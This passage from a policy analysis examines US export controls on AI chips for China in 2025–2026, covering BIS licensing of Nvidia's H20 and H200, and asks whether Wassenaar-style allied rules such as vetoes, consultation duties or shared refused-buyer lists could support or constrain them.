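Keeping the entry up to date would be difficult. After the United States restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 in October 2022, the company designed versions for China that exchanged data with one another at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. Even acting alone, the United States took about a year to restrict those versions, and Nvidia then produced another chip, the H20. Wassenaar's members normally change their lists once a year, and only by consensus. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* adds that the early American thresholds did not fully account for how far a developer could get by combining many weaker chips.

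The table compares the parts of the November rule with what a common list could do.

| Part of the American rule | Could a list-based regime carry it? |
|---|---|
| Licence for chips going to the five countries | Yes. A list entry can require a licence for every destination |
| Exemption for American-owned companies | Hardly. Other members would want the same for their own companies |
| Licence for chips going to a data centre with large Chinese customers | Partly. The exporting government could ask about customers before licensing the sale |
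| Licence when an existing data centre takes on such customers | No. No listed item crosses a border at that point |

Members could try to control the trained model that the customer takes home by adding a list entry for its weights, the numbers that make up most of the model and determine how it responds. The United States had such an entry in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that it never enforced, and the November rule removed it. A Wassenaar entry would not cover a file of weights leaving Malaysia unless Malaysia, which is not a member, chose to apply it. It also would not affect a customer that rents chips to run a model and receives only the answers.

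### American licensing in 2025 and 2026

American diplomats who sought a no-undercut rule in 2000 assumed that the United States would nearly always be the government refusing a sale. Recent U.S. decisions on AI chips do not fit that assumption.

| Date | American policy on AI chips for China |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Halts sales of the H20 |
| July–August 2025 | Reverses the halt, then approves the H20 and AMD's MI308 in return for 15% of the proceeds |
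| December 2025 | President Trump announces that approved Chinese customers may buy the more powerful H200 |
| January 2026 | Replaces a presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review |
| November 2026 | Restricts overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies |

*Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) gives the dates of the H20's halt and return, and the terms of the August approval come from the Congressional Research Service. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the January change by saying that controlled H200 sales would strengthen American technology, in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

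In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limited Nvidia's H200 exports to China to half the number it had shipped to customers in the United States. Nvidia also had to certify that Chinese orders would not delay American ones. An independent American laboratory had to test samples before export, and the Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. These are conditions for trade with a rival, and most of them would serve no purpose in a policy of technology denial.

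The easier policy applied only to chips exported from the United States. BIS kept its presumption of denial for the same chips leaving any other country, so a German company that wanted to send spare H200s to China could expect a refusal. H200s therefore went from Taiwan to the United States before going on to China. Washington could justify the detour by the need for testing, but the detour also let the US government collect a 25% tariff. Similar arrangements had made European officials suspicious of American motives in CoCom.

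Companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information for China* (2026). That is about 26%, though some of the remaining applications could have been pending or withdrawn rather than refused. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although some approved buyers were added to that list only after BIS had licensed the sales.

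Kessler also pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet the same administration produced the November restrictions. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) acknowledges that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote them and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue them ("super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI). An ally trying to follow American policy in 2026 would have had to choose between these conflicting positions.

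Far fewer chips arrived than BIS approved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and are marked "Approved, not shipped" in the records. In July, Kessler told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, but announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. By then Beijing was restricting imports, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission, according to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune.

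### If allies had been able to say no

Under a CoCom-style veto, Japan or the Netherlands could have blocked all of those licences, and either might have had a motive. While BIS was approving chips for Tencent, members of Congress were introducing the MATCH Act to make Dutch and Japanese companies give up tool sales. A Dutch minister with a veto could have offered to restrict immersion machines only if Washington held back the H200. It is less clear that an ally would have used the veto on security grounds, since allied governments have generally been more willing than Washington to trade with China.

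A no-undercut rule would have given the allies much less power, because it applies only after an earlier refusal, and no ally has an equivalent chip of its own whose export it could refuse. An ally could perhaps have met that condition by refusing to let a local company resell H200s to Tencent. Under the Australia Group's version of the rule, Washington would then have had to consult that ally before licensing Nvidia's sale to Tencent, but could still have approved it. A version that strictly prohibited undercutting would have blocked the sale.

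The US government would probably not accept either a veto or a prohibition. President Trump allowed H200 sales after a summit with President Xi, and he could not have made that decision alone if the Dutch or Japanese government had been able to overrule it. The US government also earned money from the sales. CoCom's history casts some doubt on this conclusion, because the United States accepted a veto over its own exports for more than 40 years. But its partners refused none of its requests between 1974 and 1977, so the veto had little effect on its exports in those years.

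Americans who want stricter licensing are looking to Congress instead. EconoTimes' *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls* (2026) reports that the defence bill congressional leaders were preparing in early December included two bills on AI chips. It also reports that Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington research centre, thinks scrutiny of Nvidia has made tighter restrictions more likely. A law would restrain the administration without giving foreign governments a say.

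### Which rules would help

Naming target countries would help most with rented computing. A licence application for a machine ordered by a Chinese factory shows that the machine is going to China, but an application for chips going to a data centre in Brazil shows only Brazil, even if the data centre's customers are Chinese. Officials have to ask where those customers have their headquarters, and they need a list of countries for which the answer matters. The American rule has such a list, which includes Russia, and Wassenaar's members could not adopt it without Russia's consent. A rule against all large Chinese customers would also be hard to reconcile with the members' pledge on civil transactions.

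Sharing the names of refused buyers would be more useful for chips than for chipmaking tools. The tools go to a small number of advanced chip factories, most of which officials already know by name, but a chip smuggler can quickly set up a new trading company. The House committee says that Nvidia's own applications relied on intermediaries that may have been fronts for smuggling. If Washington refused one of these companies, a prompt notice with its name and address could alert officials in other countries. Wassenaar's half-yearly totals omit the names, and they go to Russia but not to Singapore or Malaysia, where officials would have the most use for the names.

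A duty to consult would do little to support an American refusal, since no other member has an equivalent chip to sell. It might help among countries that host data centres. A Chinese company that loses its supplier in Thailand can look for another in Sweden, and the Swedish government may not know why the Thai arrangement ended. But the Australia Group's wording would have to change to cover such cases, because it applies to exports, not to customers for a service.

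Conditions on what buyers do with the chips later would matter more than any of these rules. Wassenaar's founding text already aims to prevent unauthorised re-transfers, and members could agree to license AI chips only to buyers who promise not to resell them or rent them to certain customers. Such promises are hard to check. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require specialised cloud companies to verify their users' identity and location with a special tool. That could reveal more than an inspector could learn by counting processors, though a front company can pass an identity check with genuine papers. The United States can also punish a broken promise by cutting off a data centre's access to Nvidia's next chips, which would soon leave it behind, but most Wassenaar members supply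 nothing that a data centre would miss as much.

Wassenaar has the wrong members for controlling AI chips. Taiwan, which makes the chips, is outside it, as are the five countries that BIS singled out as diversion risks. Russia is a member and could block their admission, and no current member formally recognises Taiwan as a state. The United States can deal with these places more easily through its own law or through separate agreements with each government. Their cooperation would still help, because the United States has to rely on local customs officers to inspect shipments in a country such as Malaysia.

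### Do controls speed up Chinese chips?

Huang has argued for years against broad restrictions. In April 2026 he said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). His reasoning resembles ASML's about tools. Refusing to sell to China gives Chinese suppliers customers, whose money pays for research. With chips, the customers' programmers also start writing software for Chinese hardware. By this reasoning, after some years China no longer needs Nvidia, and Washington has lost the market and its leverage.

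There is evidence that Chinese chipmakers have progressed under the controls. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, well beyond the 14- to 16-nanometre limit that the American rules were meant to enforce. Huawei also has its own line of AI chips, Ascend, and BIS judged in May 2025 that the company had developed them in violation of American controls. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese chips had already taken over the home market by August 2026, when the first H200s reached China.

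The best reply is how China responded when Washington relaxed its policy. If refusals were the main reason for China's effort, an offer of H200s should have weakened it. Instead, Beijing admitted the chips only case by case and made companies keep most of their American-licensed allowance outside the mainland, as James reports. Even before BIS issued its January rule, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had said that China was rejecting the H200 (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Chinese chips' market share therefore reflects Beijing's protection as well as American refusals. Beijing may protect its industry partly because earlier refusals taught it not to depend on Nvidia, as a supporter of Huang's view could argue, but China adopted its self-sufficiency policy in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls on AI chips.

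Market share is also a poor guide to quality when the government limits imports. Chinese internet companies still wanted the H200, and several had obtained about 10,000 each by November. China has pressed the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which some experts regard as the main obstacle to making more Ascend chips. Chinese processors are evidently good enough to sell in China, but their makers cannot yet meet all the demand.

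The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that selling H200s also gives Chinese developers more computing power than they would otherwise have and helps them build better models. For a government that wants to hold China back, this disadvantage is immediate, while any slowdown in Chinese chipmaking would come later, if Beijing allowed it at all.

The effect of refusing to sell China chips depends heavily on whether suppliers also refuse to sell it the tools to make them. If China can buy the tools, its chipmakers get both a protected market and the means to supply it. If it can't, the extra customers are worth less to them, because their factories cannot expand fast enough to meet the demand. The United States can largely control the sale of the best chips by itself, but it needs the Netherlands and Japan to help withhold the tools.
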